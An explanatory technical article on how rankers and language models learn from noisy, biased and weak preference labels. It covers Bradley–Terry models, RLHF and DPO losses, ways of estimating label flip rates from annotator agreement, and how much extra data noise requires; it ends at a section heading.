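# Learning from noisy, weak and biased preferences: how rankers and language models cope with wrong labels

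## Preference labels and the ways they go wrong

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from judgements that one item is better than another, rather than from correct answers or scores. Search engines use these judgements to order web pages, recommenders use them to choose films, and developers of language models use them to make chatbots more helpful. Many of these judgements are wrong. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) put the share at 20 to 40% of the preference pairs used to train language models.

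The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of two items for the same query or prompt and a label that marks one as better. For example, a search for "soda pop and oral hygiene" might return a dentist's page about sugar and enamel and a shop that sells soft drinks. An assessor would mark the dentist's page as better. For a chatbot, the prompt might ask in which year the Berlin Wall fell. One response gives 1989 in a single line, while the other gives 1991 in three polished paragraphs. The label should favour the short response, but a hurried labeller may choose the long one, and the stored data will contain no sign of the mistake.

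### Why people compare instead of scoring

People find it harder to score items than to compare them, and they agree less on the scores. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) asked six assessors to judge web pages for 51 search queries, sometimes by grading a page on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect and sometimes by comparing two pages side by side. When one assessor preferred a page in a comparison, another agreed in 75 to 77% of cases, compared with 66 to 67% for preferences inferred from the grades. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 2.87 seconds against 6.33 for a grade.

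Some of that gap in agreement depends on how one treats ties. Two pages often received the same grade, and the researchers broke those ties with a simulated coin toss. If assessors would have agreed on more than about 80% of the ties, grades would have shown higher agreement than preferences. The assessors were also Microsoft employees with experience of judging pages, so the figures may overstate how well ordinary labellers agree. Still, the advantage of preferences fits other work. Clarke and Vtyurina (2020) note that preference judgements match users' clicks better than independent grades do.

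A second reason, which matters more for robots and chatbots than for search, is that people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. People typically took three to five seconds to answer.

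Comparing every pair of items takes many judgments, since even 15 pages make 105 pairs. Carterette and colleagues found that assessors who preferred page 1 to page 2 and page 2 to page 3 also preferred page 1 to page 3 in over 99% of cases, so a sorting procedure can skip most pairs. This consistency also makes it reasonable to summarise each item by a single number.

### The Bradley–Terry model

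The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every item a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}=\sigma(s_A-s_B)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance of being preferred. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

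*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) proposes an explicit measure of a model's simplicity and shows that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry maximises it. This makes Bradley–Terry a sensible default, but it is not evidence that labellers behave as the model assumes.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change its predictions, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. It also allows for mistakes, with the worse item winning 12% of comparisons when the true difference is 2 and 38% when it is 0.5. A label that contradicts the order of the scores is therefore compatible with the model. Cycles are harder to fit. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, imagines a confused judge who ranks page 1 above page 2, page 2 above page 3 and page 3 above page 1. No set of scores puts the preferred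 page ahead in all three pairs.

### One loss for rankers, reward models and language models

Training goes from labels back to scores. Let the margin $m$ be the model's score for the item with the "better" label minus its score for the other item. The pairwise logistic loss is

$$\ell(m)=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)=-\log\sigma(m)$$

*Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) introduced RankNet, a ranker that uses this loss. For each pair of pages under one query, a neural network computes two scores, and the logistic function converts their difference into a probability. Training adjusts the network to move that probability towards the label. When the scores are tied ($m=0$), the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, so training still adjusts the network. The loss falls to 0.13 at $m=2$ and rises to 2.13 at $m=-2$, then grows almost linearly as the margin becomes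 more negative.

The slope of the loss matters as much as its value when labels may be wrong. The size of the slope at margin $m$ is $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. A pair that the model orders against its label thus moves the parameters about seven times as much as a pair that it orders in agreement with the label by the same margin. If the model is right and the label is wrong, the wrong label gets this extra weight.

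*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) states that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the frequency with which one item beats the other in the labels. That frequency includes the labellers' errors. The formula is also used outside search, and *Learning to Rank for Selected Configuration Interaction* (2026) applies it in quantum chemistry to pick out the most important terms of a wave function.

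In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the same loss trains a reward model, which gives a single score $r(x,y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The margin is now $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A second stage then trains the policy $\pi$, the language model that writes the responses, to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is usually a copy of the policy from before this training. The divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so subtracting it discourages the policy from moving far from the reference.

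Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of that second stage. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

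The term $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is the pairwise logistic loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-m_\theta}\right)\right],\qquad m_\theta=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

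The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the preference pairs, $m_\theta$ is the margin, and $\theta$ is the policy's parameters. A response's implicit reward depends on how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model, and is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The number $\beta$ sets how much change in probability a given margin requires. To reach a margin of 2 with $\beta=0.5$, the policy must raise the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by a factor of about 55 relative to the reference. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 485 million, which is plausible because the probability of a whole response is a product over all its words. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

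### Five departures from clean labels

A preference label is clean when it identifies the item that is better by the standard the system is meant to serve. Labels can be wrong by this standard, or violate a learner's assumptions about them, in five ways.

| Departure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Every label has the same chance of pointing the wrong way, whatever the pair | An assessor presses the left key when she means the right one |
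| Margin-dependent noise | Errors are more likely when the two items are close in quality | Two dentists' pages are almost equally useful, and the assessor picks the slightly worse one |
| Biased labels | Errors lean in a consistent direction | Labellers favour the three-paragraph answer because it is long |
| Weak feedback | The label is right, but the better item is only slightly better and may be far from the best | A user rents a film that suits him a little more than the one on offer |
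| Adversarial labels | Someone changes labels on purpose | A shop pays people to click on its own page |

The flip rate, $\varepsilon$, is the probability that a label is wrong. It is the same for every pair under random flips but varies from pair to pair under margin-dependent noise. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for training simulated robots from preferences, simulates the two kinds of noise separately in its artificial teachers. One setting makes the teacher less certain about close calls, and another flips the resulting label with probability $\varepsilon$. Gao and colleagues do much the same for language models. They also simulate an imperfect reward model by adding Gaussian noise to each response's true score, which again causes errors mostly on close pairs.

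Real labellers probably make both kinds of error. Christiano and colleagues found that the plain Bradley–Terry formula predicted too few errors in obvious cases, since people still make mistakes however large the gap. They therefore assumed that 10% of answers were uniformly random. Half of those are right by chance, so the error rate never falls below 5%. At a score difference of 2, this assumption lowers the better item's chance of being chosen from 88% to 84%.

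Bias comes instead from what labellers attend to. In the user study of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot. On some pairs, most preferred the clip with the lower task score because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy. Whether these labels are wrong depends on the goal. They mislead a designer who wants the task done efficiently, but they are a better guide than the task score for one who wants movement that people like to watch. Clicks are also biased, towards results near the top of the page.

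Weak feedback belongs in the table because it can mislead a learner even when the label is correct. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, describe a search engine that shows pages in the order A, B, C, D and sees clicks on B and D. One can infer that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. This inference is correct, but a page further down that the user never saw might be better than all four. A learner would go wrong if it treated B, D, A, C as the best possible ranking, but reversing or deleting the label would throw away correct information.

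Even a few adversarial labels can be dangerous, because an attacker can choose which pairs to alter. Someone who can alter 1% of a dataset can put all the changes on pairs that mention one product. Among those pairs, the altered labels may outnumber the honest ones, while the flip rate of the whole dataset barely changes.

### Why more data cures noise and hardens bias

If many labellers compare the two answers about the Berlin Wall and each independently errs with probability 30%, the correct answer wins about 70% of the labels. The uncertainty on that figure (one standard error) is about 5 percentage points after 100 labels and about half a point after 10,000, so more labels make it clearer that the majority favours the correct answer.

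Now suppose that a taste for length leads 60% of labellers to choose the long, wrong answer. After 100 labels, that answer has about 60% of the votes, give or take 5 points. After 10,000, it still has 60%, give or take half a point. The extra 9,900 labels have only increased confidence in the wrong answer. More labels from the same people cannot expose the problem, since these labellers agree with one another as much as unbiased ones might. Exposing it takes an outside standard, such as an expert's fact-check.

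Averaging many labels corrects random errors only if the better item wins more than half of its comparisons. Where each pair has only one label, the averaging has to happen across similar pairs. Random flips also pull every win rate towards 50%, so a model may learn the right order but score differences that are too small.

### Fixed data, online learning and regret

The labels discussed so far are all collected before training starts, as in standard DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as training on a fixed set of preference pairs. An engineer can audit that set for mistakes, but the learner cannot get a second label for a doubtful pair.

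In online learning, the learner acts, receives a label and acts again, so its actions determine which labels it sees next. In the robot system of Christiano and colleagues, for example, the policy repeatedly produced new behaviour, people compared clips of it, and the system refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Fresh comparisons improved the results and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward. Online feedback can be dueling, where the system shows two items and the user says which is better, or coactive, where the system shows one item and the user returns an improved one, for instance by editing a draft.

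A wrong label can do a different kind of harm when a system's choices affect which labels it collects next. Suppose a search engine tries out a new page, a user accidentally clicks a competing page, and the engine counts this against the new page and stops showing it. The new page then collects no labels that could correct the error. The engine could get more labels by showing the page again, but this isn't possible with a fixed dataset.

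The usual yardstick for online learning is regret, the shortfall of the learner's choices against the best available ones. Shivaswamy and Joachims define it as an average over $T$ rounds:

$$\text{REG}_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\right)$$

In round $t$ the learner sees a context $x_t$, such as a query, and presents an item $y_t$. The best possible item is $y_t^*$, and $U$ is the true usefulness to the user. If the best item is always worth 10 and the learner presents items worth 6, 8 and 9, its regrets are 4, 2 and 1, which sum to 7 and average 2.33. If the user responds to the first item with one worth 7, the regret for that round is still 4, because regret is measured against the best item, not the user's suggestion. The learner never observes these values, only the user's preferences.

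Some papers report the sum instead of the average, and the two are easy to confuse. Summed regret that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ is the same result as average regret per round that shrinks toward zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

### The order of work

Anyone training on unreliable preference labels should first estimate how many are wrong and what kind of error they contain, since a correction for random flips does not remove a shared bias toward long answers. The estimate helps predict how much the errors will affect training, and sometimes the effect is too small to need correcting. The next step is to choose a learner and consider whether new labels can still be collected. Correcting the loss or the labels comes after that, because a correction based on a bad estimate can do more harm than the original errors. The last step is to test the result on judgements not used in training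 and against kinds of error that the correction did not assume.

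## Estimating how many labels are wrong, and in what way

A preference dataset rarely comes with the correct labels, so an engineer has to estimate its flip rate from other evidence. She can compare annotators' labels, check a sample against experts, test whether surface features such as length predict the labels, or ask the same annotator the same question twice. Each method misses some kinds of error.

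### From agreement to a flip rate

Many datasets already hold several labels for some of their pairs, which makes agreement the cheapest evidence. Suppose that every pair has one correct answer and that two annotators each err with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$a=(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2$$

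It follows that $2a-1=(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. For annotators who do better than chance, this gives

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With 73% agreement, $2a-1$ is 0.46, its square root is about 0.68, and the flip rate is about 16%. With 63% agreement, the flip rate is about 24.5%. The flip rate is lower than the rate of disagreement because an error by either annotator alone makes them disagree.

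A bias that annotators share makes this estimate too low. Suppose that on 20% of pairs the longer answer is worse but every annotator chooses it, while on the rest annotators err independently 10% of the time. The true flip rate is 28%, but two annotators agree on about 86% of pairs, so the formula gives 8%. Margin-dependent noise also lowers the estimate, but by less. If nobody errs on half of the pairs and everyone errs independently 40% of the time on the other half, the true flip rate is 20% and the formula gives 14%.

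Differences of taste make the estimate too high. If 70% of people like short answers, 30% like long ones, and everyone reports their taste faithfully, two people agree 58% of the time. The formula then gives a flip rate of 30%, the share of people in the minority. Whether their labels are wrong depends on whether the system should serve the majority's taste or each user's own.

### What the range of 20 to 40% rests on

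The often-quoted range of 20 to 40% comes from a table that Gao and colleagues compiled in 2024. They define noise as disagreement with the ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts, but much of the table measures something else. Its entry for human labels, 19 to 37%, is the rate at which two people disagreed with each other in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In that study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbot answers to 80 questions. Two of them agreed in 81% of cases when both had a definite preference, and in 63% when ties counted as a third possible answer.

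If the errors were independent, 81% agreement would mean a flip rate of about 11%. This calculation does not apply to the 63%, because one annotator may call a tie where another sees a slight difference, and neither has picked the worse answer.

One of the table's entries for AI labels, 15 to 34%, comes from the same study. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 85% of cases excluding ties and 66% including them. People agreed with each other less often than that, so GPT-4's 15% disagreement with them cannot simply be its error rate. The 85% is also slightly inflated, because the researchers asked GPT-4 twice with the answers in swapped order and counted a changed verdict as a tie, which removed many of its doubtful judgements from the figure.

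The table lists error rates between 21.3% and 36.8% for reward models. Researchers usually measure these errors against human labels, which are sometimes wrong too. If the labels and the reward model are each wrong on 15% of pairs, independently of each other, they disagree on 25.5% of pairs.

Papers that cite the range tend to drop these distinctions. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the claim that 20 to 40% of the pairs in alignment datasets can be noisy. It is safer to treat it as a range for disagreement. If two annotators make errors independently and at the same rate, disagreement of 20 to 40% corresponds to flip rates of 11 to 28%.

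Newer measurements are similar. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement near 80% between people on 300 preference samples, and above 90% between language models. Language models learn from overlapping text and may share tendencies, so their higher agreement is weak evidence that they are more accurate. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two larger datasets with several annotators per pair. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose opposite sides, leaving out pairs on which nobody had a strong preference.

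| Source | Who labelled | Result | Flip rate if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Two people, ties excluded | 81% agreement | 11% |
| *TaP* | Two people | Near 80% agreement | 11% |
| *TaP* | Two language models | Over 90% agreement | 5% or less |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four people per pair (MultiPref, 10,000 pairs) | 39% of pairs diverge | About 12% |
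| Zhang and colleagues | Three to five people per pair (HelpSteer2, 12,000 pairs) | 24% of pairs diverge | About 5 to 9% |

The last two flip rates are rough estimates, since the calculation ignores ties and the rule about strong preferences. They are much lower than the shares of diverging pairs because one dissenter among four people is enough to make a pair diverge.

### Checking a sample against experts

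Experts can expose a bias that all the annotators share, provided the experts do not share it. If the experts reject 60 of 300 randomly chosen labels, the estimated flip rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Experts also make mistakes, and if they err independently at rate $e$ and reject a share $d$ of the labels, the corrected estimate is $(d-e)/(1-2e)$. With an expert error rate of 5%, the estimate falls from 20% to about 17%.

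The experts should not see the labels they are checking. When raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had probably noticed a mistake of their own, but others may have deferred to GPT-4.

This check works best when a question has a factual answer, such as the year the Berlin Wall fell, and less well when experts follow different standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) attributes disagreement among mental-health experts to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their ratings cannot reconcile. In such cases, the estimated error rate depends on which expert checks the labels.

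### Looking for length and position in the labels

An expert sample may show that labels are biased without showing why. A regression can help here. For each pair, let $\Delta L$ be the length of the first response minus that of the second, in hundreds of words, and let $\Delta Q$ be the difference in a separate quality score, for instance from experts. One then fits

$$P(\text{first response chosen})=\sigma(b+w_L\,\Delta L+w_Q\,\Delta Q)$$

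If $w_L=0.4$, a response that is 100 words longer but equal in quality wins about 60% of the time. If the order of the responses is random, $b$ measures position bias. A value of 0.2 means the first of two equal responses wins 55% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) fits a logistic model of this kind to people's choices between chatbot responses, using features of content and style. On 291 clear preferences from people outside its training data, the model predicted 72.8% of the choices correctly.

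Length can predict the labels even when the labellers have no bias towards it, because longer answers often contain more useful material. The regression therefore needs $\Delta Q$, and the quality score must come from someone without the same taste for length. A cleaner test changes only the suspect feature. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* padded answers with repetitive lists and asked AI judges whether the new version was better. All of the judges sometimes preferred the padded version, GPT-4 much less often than the others. Swapping the order of two answers isolates the effect of position in the same way. In one such test, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and in 77.5% when its instructions included examples of good judgements.

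A regression finds only the biases that someone thought to include. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists confidence bias, a preference for fluent wrong answers, among the common errors in preference data, and only a fact-check would reveal it. If half of the annotators favour long answers and half favour short ones, their preferences may also cancel out, leaving $w_L$ close to zero even though length influences many of the choices. Fitting a separate coefficient for each annotator would reveal this, given enough labels per person.

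### Asking the same annotator again

Asking people the same question again measures how often they depart from their own usual preference, which comparisons between people cannot do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same response pairs with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called a response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", as one would expect from margin-dependent noise. Differences between people cannot explain these changes, because each participant judged responses to their own queries.

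Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the opposite answer. If all the changes were reversals, the agreement formula would give a 20% chance of a slip per answer.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) recommends checking an annotator's consistency by looking for cycles, where she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because this needs no repeated questions. If she slips independently on each choice with probability $\delta$, her three choices among three items form a cycle with probability $\delta(1-\delta)$, or 9% when $\delta$ is 10%. The search assessors studied by Carterette and colleagues were over 99% consistent by this kind of test, which suggests a slip rate of 1% or less, yet they disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time.

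The test misses mistakes that swap two neighbouring items in an annotator's ranking, so it can't show that nearly all of their disagreement was stable. An annotator whose real order is A, B, C and who mistakenly puts B above A ends up with B, A, C, which contains no cycle. A cycle can also arise without carelessness, for example if she judges two of the pairs on grammar and the third on fluency.

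Having an AI model label the same texts twice gives almost no information about how many labels are wrong, because a model that makes the same mistakes both times still agrees with itself. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), Llama labelled 1,000 texts for empathy twice and scored 0.99 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between Llama and a GPT model was lower, at 0.80.

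### Conflicting scores for similar prompts

Few existing datasets contain planned repeats, so *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses accidental ones. They come from PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of at least 15 points between the scores, on a 100-point scale, as a conflict. By this standard, the median annotator's scores conflicted on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

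These figures are not error rates, because similar prompts are often different questions. The main PRISM analysis found 136 conflicts among 683 pairs. In 135 of the conflicts the prompts were identical, but only 65 of those also had identical responses, and only 44 of the 65 had responses from the same model. Two different responses to one prompt may well deserve different scores. In a much wider search, the conflict rate was 54% for loosely similar prompts and 55% for identical ones. Careless scoring could explain why these rates are so close, but so could scores that depend on the response and very little on the prompt.

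The 44 exact repeats are more convincing. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. But the researchers selected these repeats because their scores conflicted, so the sample does not show how often people score exact repeats consistently.

In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged only three of those pairs equivalent. In one of the other four, one prompt asks how to win the trust of children under 12 online and the other asks the same about teenagers aged 14 to 16, so different scores are reasonable. On the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of observations differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by 16 to 30. Over all seven pairs, a closer analysis classed 11.6% of observations as strongly inconsistent, about a third of the share that differed by more than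 15 points. Even a real shift of 15 points reverses a preference between two items only if their scores were close.

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators moves average harm ratings by more than 13 points and flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They measured consistency by comparing how much a person's scores vary within a theme with how much random sets of that person's scores vary. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of annotators, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the other half did. It is unclear how these counts produce 18.6%.

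An annotator whose ratings vary little within a theme is not necessarily right. A theme can include both mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who distinguishes them carefully will vary more than one who rates everything as severe. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators by this variation improves a reward model.

### Different people or careless answers

Many researchers object to calling disagreement noise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points to PRISM, whose 1,500 participants from 75 countries wanted different things from a chatbot. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* cites DICES, a dataset of safety ratings in which demographic factors predicted disagreement. Such factors would not predict random slips, and Ghafouri and colleagues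 found that demographic traits explained little of how inconsistent an annotator was.

For everyday chatbot responses, the best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who read samples of diverging pairs and coded the likely causes, often several per pair. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in a response contributed to only 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and unclear prompts. But the codes describe the responses, not what annotators were thinking. Two responses almost always differ in length, so a coder can find a plausible matter of taste even where an annotator misread an answer. The overall share of diverging pairs, 39%, doesn't show whether taste or mistakes are the main cause either, because flipping 12% of labels at random would produce about as many.

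Cao and colleagues, by contrast, call differences between people "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that learns a single preference model. That may be fair for the algorithm, but the distinction between disagreement and noise matters to whoever collects the labels. Clearer instructions and slower work can reduce careless answers, but they will not make people prefer responses of the same length.

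Repeated labels can separate the two. Let $r$ be the rate at which annotators repeat their own choice and $a$ the rate at which two annotators agree. Suppose that each person has a stable preference on each pair and departs from it at random. If $s$ is the rate at which two people's stable preferences coincide, then

$$2a-1=(2s-1)(2r-1)$$

Here is what 73% agreement between people would mean at different values of $r$:

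| Annotators repeat their own choice | Slips per answer | Stable preferences coincide |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 16% | 100% |
| 80% | 11% | 88% |
| 90% | 5% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 73% |

Carelessness explains all the disagreement in the top row, and differences between people explain all of it in the bottom row. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a pattern close to the bottom row when people rated how similar two responses were. Annotators had low agreement about similarity of meaning (an alpha of 0.33), but every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, even with the responses in reverse order. Preferences may be less stable than judgements of similarity, as the 68% after three days suggests.

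Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items in between so that people do not remember their answer. With 20 repeats and a true consistency of 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, which is enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank the rest. Reversing the order of the responses also helps detect annotators who habitually choose the left one, because their answers will change. Repeats cannot distinguish a consistent preference from a consistent mistake. For example, an annotator who always trusts the longer answer will choose it both times, even if it gives the wrong year for the Berlin Wall.

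## Predicting the damage from a given flip rate

Once an engineer has estimated the flip rate, she can predict roughly how much it will hurt training. If the flips are random, she can easily calculate how much they weaken each preference and how many extra labels would make up for it. Experiments on language models mostly agree with this calculation.

### How random flips weaken a preference

Suppose that item A beats item B with probability $p$ in clean labels, and that each label then flips with probability $\varepsilon$. The stored label favours A if A won and the label stayed as it was, or if A lost and the label flipped. The observed win probability is therefore

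$$q=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$$

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the same relation with a separate flip rate for each pair. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$q-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the better item's margin above 50% by $1-2\varepsilon$. At a flip rate of 20% the factor is 0.6, so an item that wins 80% of clean comparisons wins 68% of the observed ones. The better item stays ahead as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. At one half the labels contain no information, and above it the worse item wins more often.

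A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, limits the chance that A wins no more than half of $n$ independent labels to $e^{-2n(q-1/2)^2}$. To keep that chance below 5%, one needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{2\left(q-\frac12\right)^2}=\frac{\ln 20}{2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\left(p-\frac12\right)^2}$$

The number of labels needed therefore grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. For a pair with $p=0.8$, the figures are as follows.

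| Flip rate | Observed win probability | Labels needed, relative to clean | Labels needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 | 17 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 | 27 |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 | 47 |
| 30% | 62% | 6.25 | 105 |
| 40% | 56% | 25 | 417 |

Hoeffding's bound overestimates the number of labels needed. An exact calculation shows that this pair needs only 7 clean labels, or roughly 185 labels at a flip rate of 40%, but the ratio is still about 26. The ratio is higher for pairs with an obvious winner, because clean labels on such pairs almost always agree, so flips add variation as well as shrinking the winner's lead.

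A label with flip rate $\varepsilon$ carries $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much information as a clean one, so a dataset of 20,000 pairs with 30% flips contains about as much information as 3,200 clean pairs. The forecast becomes more sensitive to errors in the estimate of $\varepsilon$ as noise rises. If the true rate lies between 15 and 25%, one needs 2 to 4 times as many labels as with clean data, compared with 11 to 100 times as many if it lies between 35 and 45%.

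A simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) supports the formula. The simulation generated preferences from a weighted sum of features and estimated the weights from labels flipped at random, at four rates from 10 to 40%. With the pairwise logistic loss, the angle between the estimated and true weights was 2.55 times as large as with correct labels. Statistical error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the formula predicts an error $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times as large, which averages 2.6 over the four rates.

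### Flipped labels no longer fit a Bradley–Terry model

Random flips also distort the scores. In a Bradley–Terry model, score gaps add up: if A is 2 points above B and B is 2 points above C, then A is 4 points above C. In clean labels, A beats B 88% of the time and C 98% of the time. With 20% flips, these figures fall to 72.8% and 78.9%. The inverse logistic function converts them back into score gaps of 0.99 between A and B, 0.99 between B and C, and 1.32 between A and C. The first two gaps add up to 1.97 rather than 1.32, so no set of scores fits all three pairs. A model trained on the flipped labels predicts fewer wins for A over B than those labels show, and more for A over C.

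The large gap shrinks most because flips cap the win rate. With 20% flips, even an item that should win every comparison loses a fifth of them, so the fitted gap for a single pair cannot exceed 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4.

This distortion does not change the ranking if every pair of items has equally many labels. The Bradley–Terry fit then orders items by their total wins, and flips shrink the differences between expected totals without changing their order. The ranking can change when some items are compared only with weak opponents. Suppose the labels compare only A with B, B with C, and C with D. A is truly 2 points above B, and B is 2 points above C, so A is 4 points above C. D is 5 points above C and therefore better than A. With 20% flips, the fit puts D only 1.36 points above C but A 1.97 points above C. It therefore ranks A over D, and more labels on the same pairs will only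 reduce the statistical uncertainty around this wrong ranking.

Preference data for language models are usually closer to this second case. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, for example, each sampled response appeared in only one pair. The model can then compare responses from different pairs only by using what it has learned about their content, and flips may make it undervalue qualities that appear mainly in lopsided pairs.

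Margin-dependent noise does not always cause this misfit. If labellers choose A with probability $\sigma((s_A-s_B)/\gamma)$, a higher $\gamma$ makes them less reliable, but it divides every score gap by the same number. The gap between A and C is still the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so the Bradley–Terry model still fits.

### New pairs or repeated labels

The same factor helps decide how to spend a labelling budget. Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong and there is money for three more. Three new pairs with one label each are worth $3\times0.36=1.08$ clean labels. The alternative is to label one pair three times and keep the majority's choice. The majority is wrong when at least two of the three labels are wrong, which happens with probability

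$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3=0.104$$

The result is worth $(1-2\times0.104)^2=0.63$ of a clean label, so the three new pairs contain about 70% more information. Their advantage shrinks as noise rises but remains at every flip rate below one half.

This comparison counts only the cost of labels. If experts have to write the responses, a new pair can cost far more than relabelling an old one. At 20% flips, labelling each pair three times gives more information for the money than labelling it once if producing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it. At 40% flips, the threshold falls to about 0.7. New pairs are usually the better purchase when a chatbot can generate them for almost nothing, while repeat labels are usually better when each pair takes an hour of a doctor's time.

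Relabelling the same pairs is also better when there are no new pairs left to label, or when the label on a particular pair itself matters, as in a test set. New pairs improve predictions on old ones only if the learner can generalise between them, which a table of separate scores for a few products cannot do.

### The controlled study of 2024

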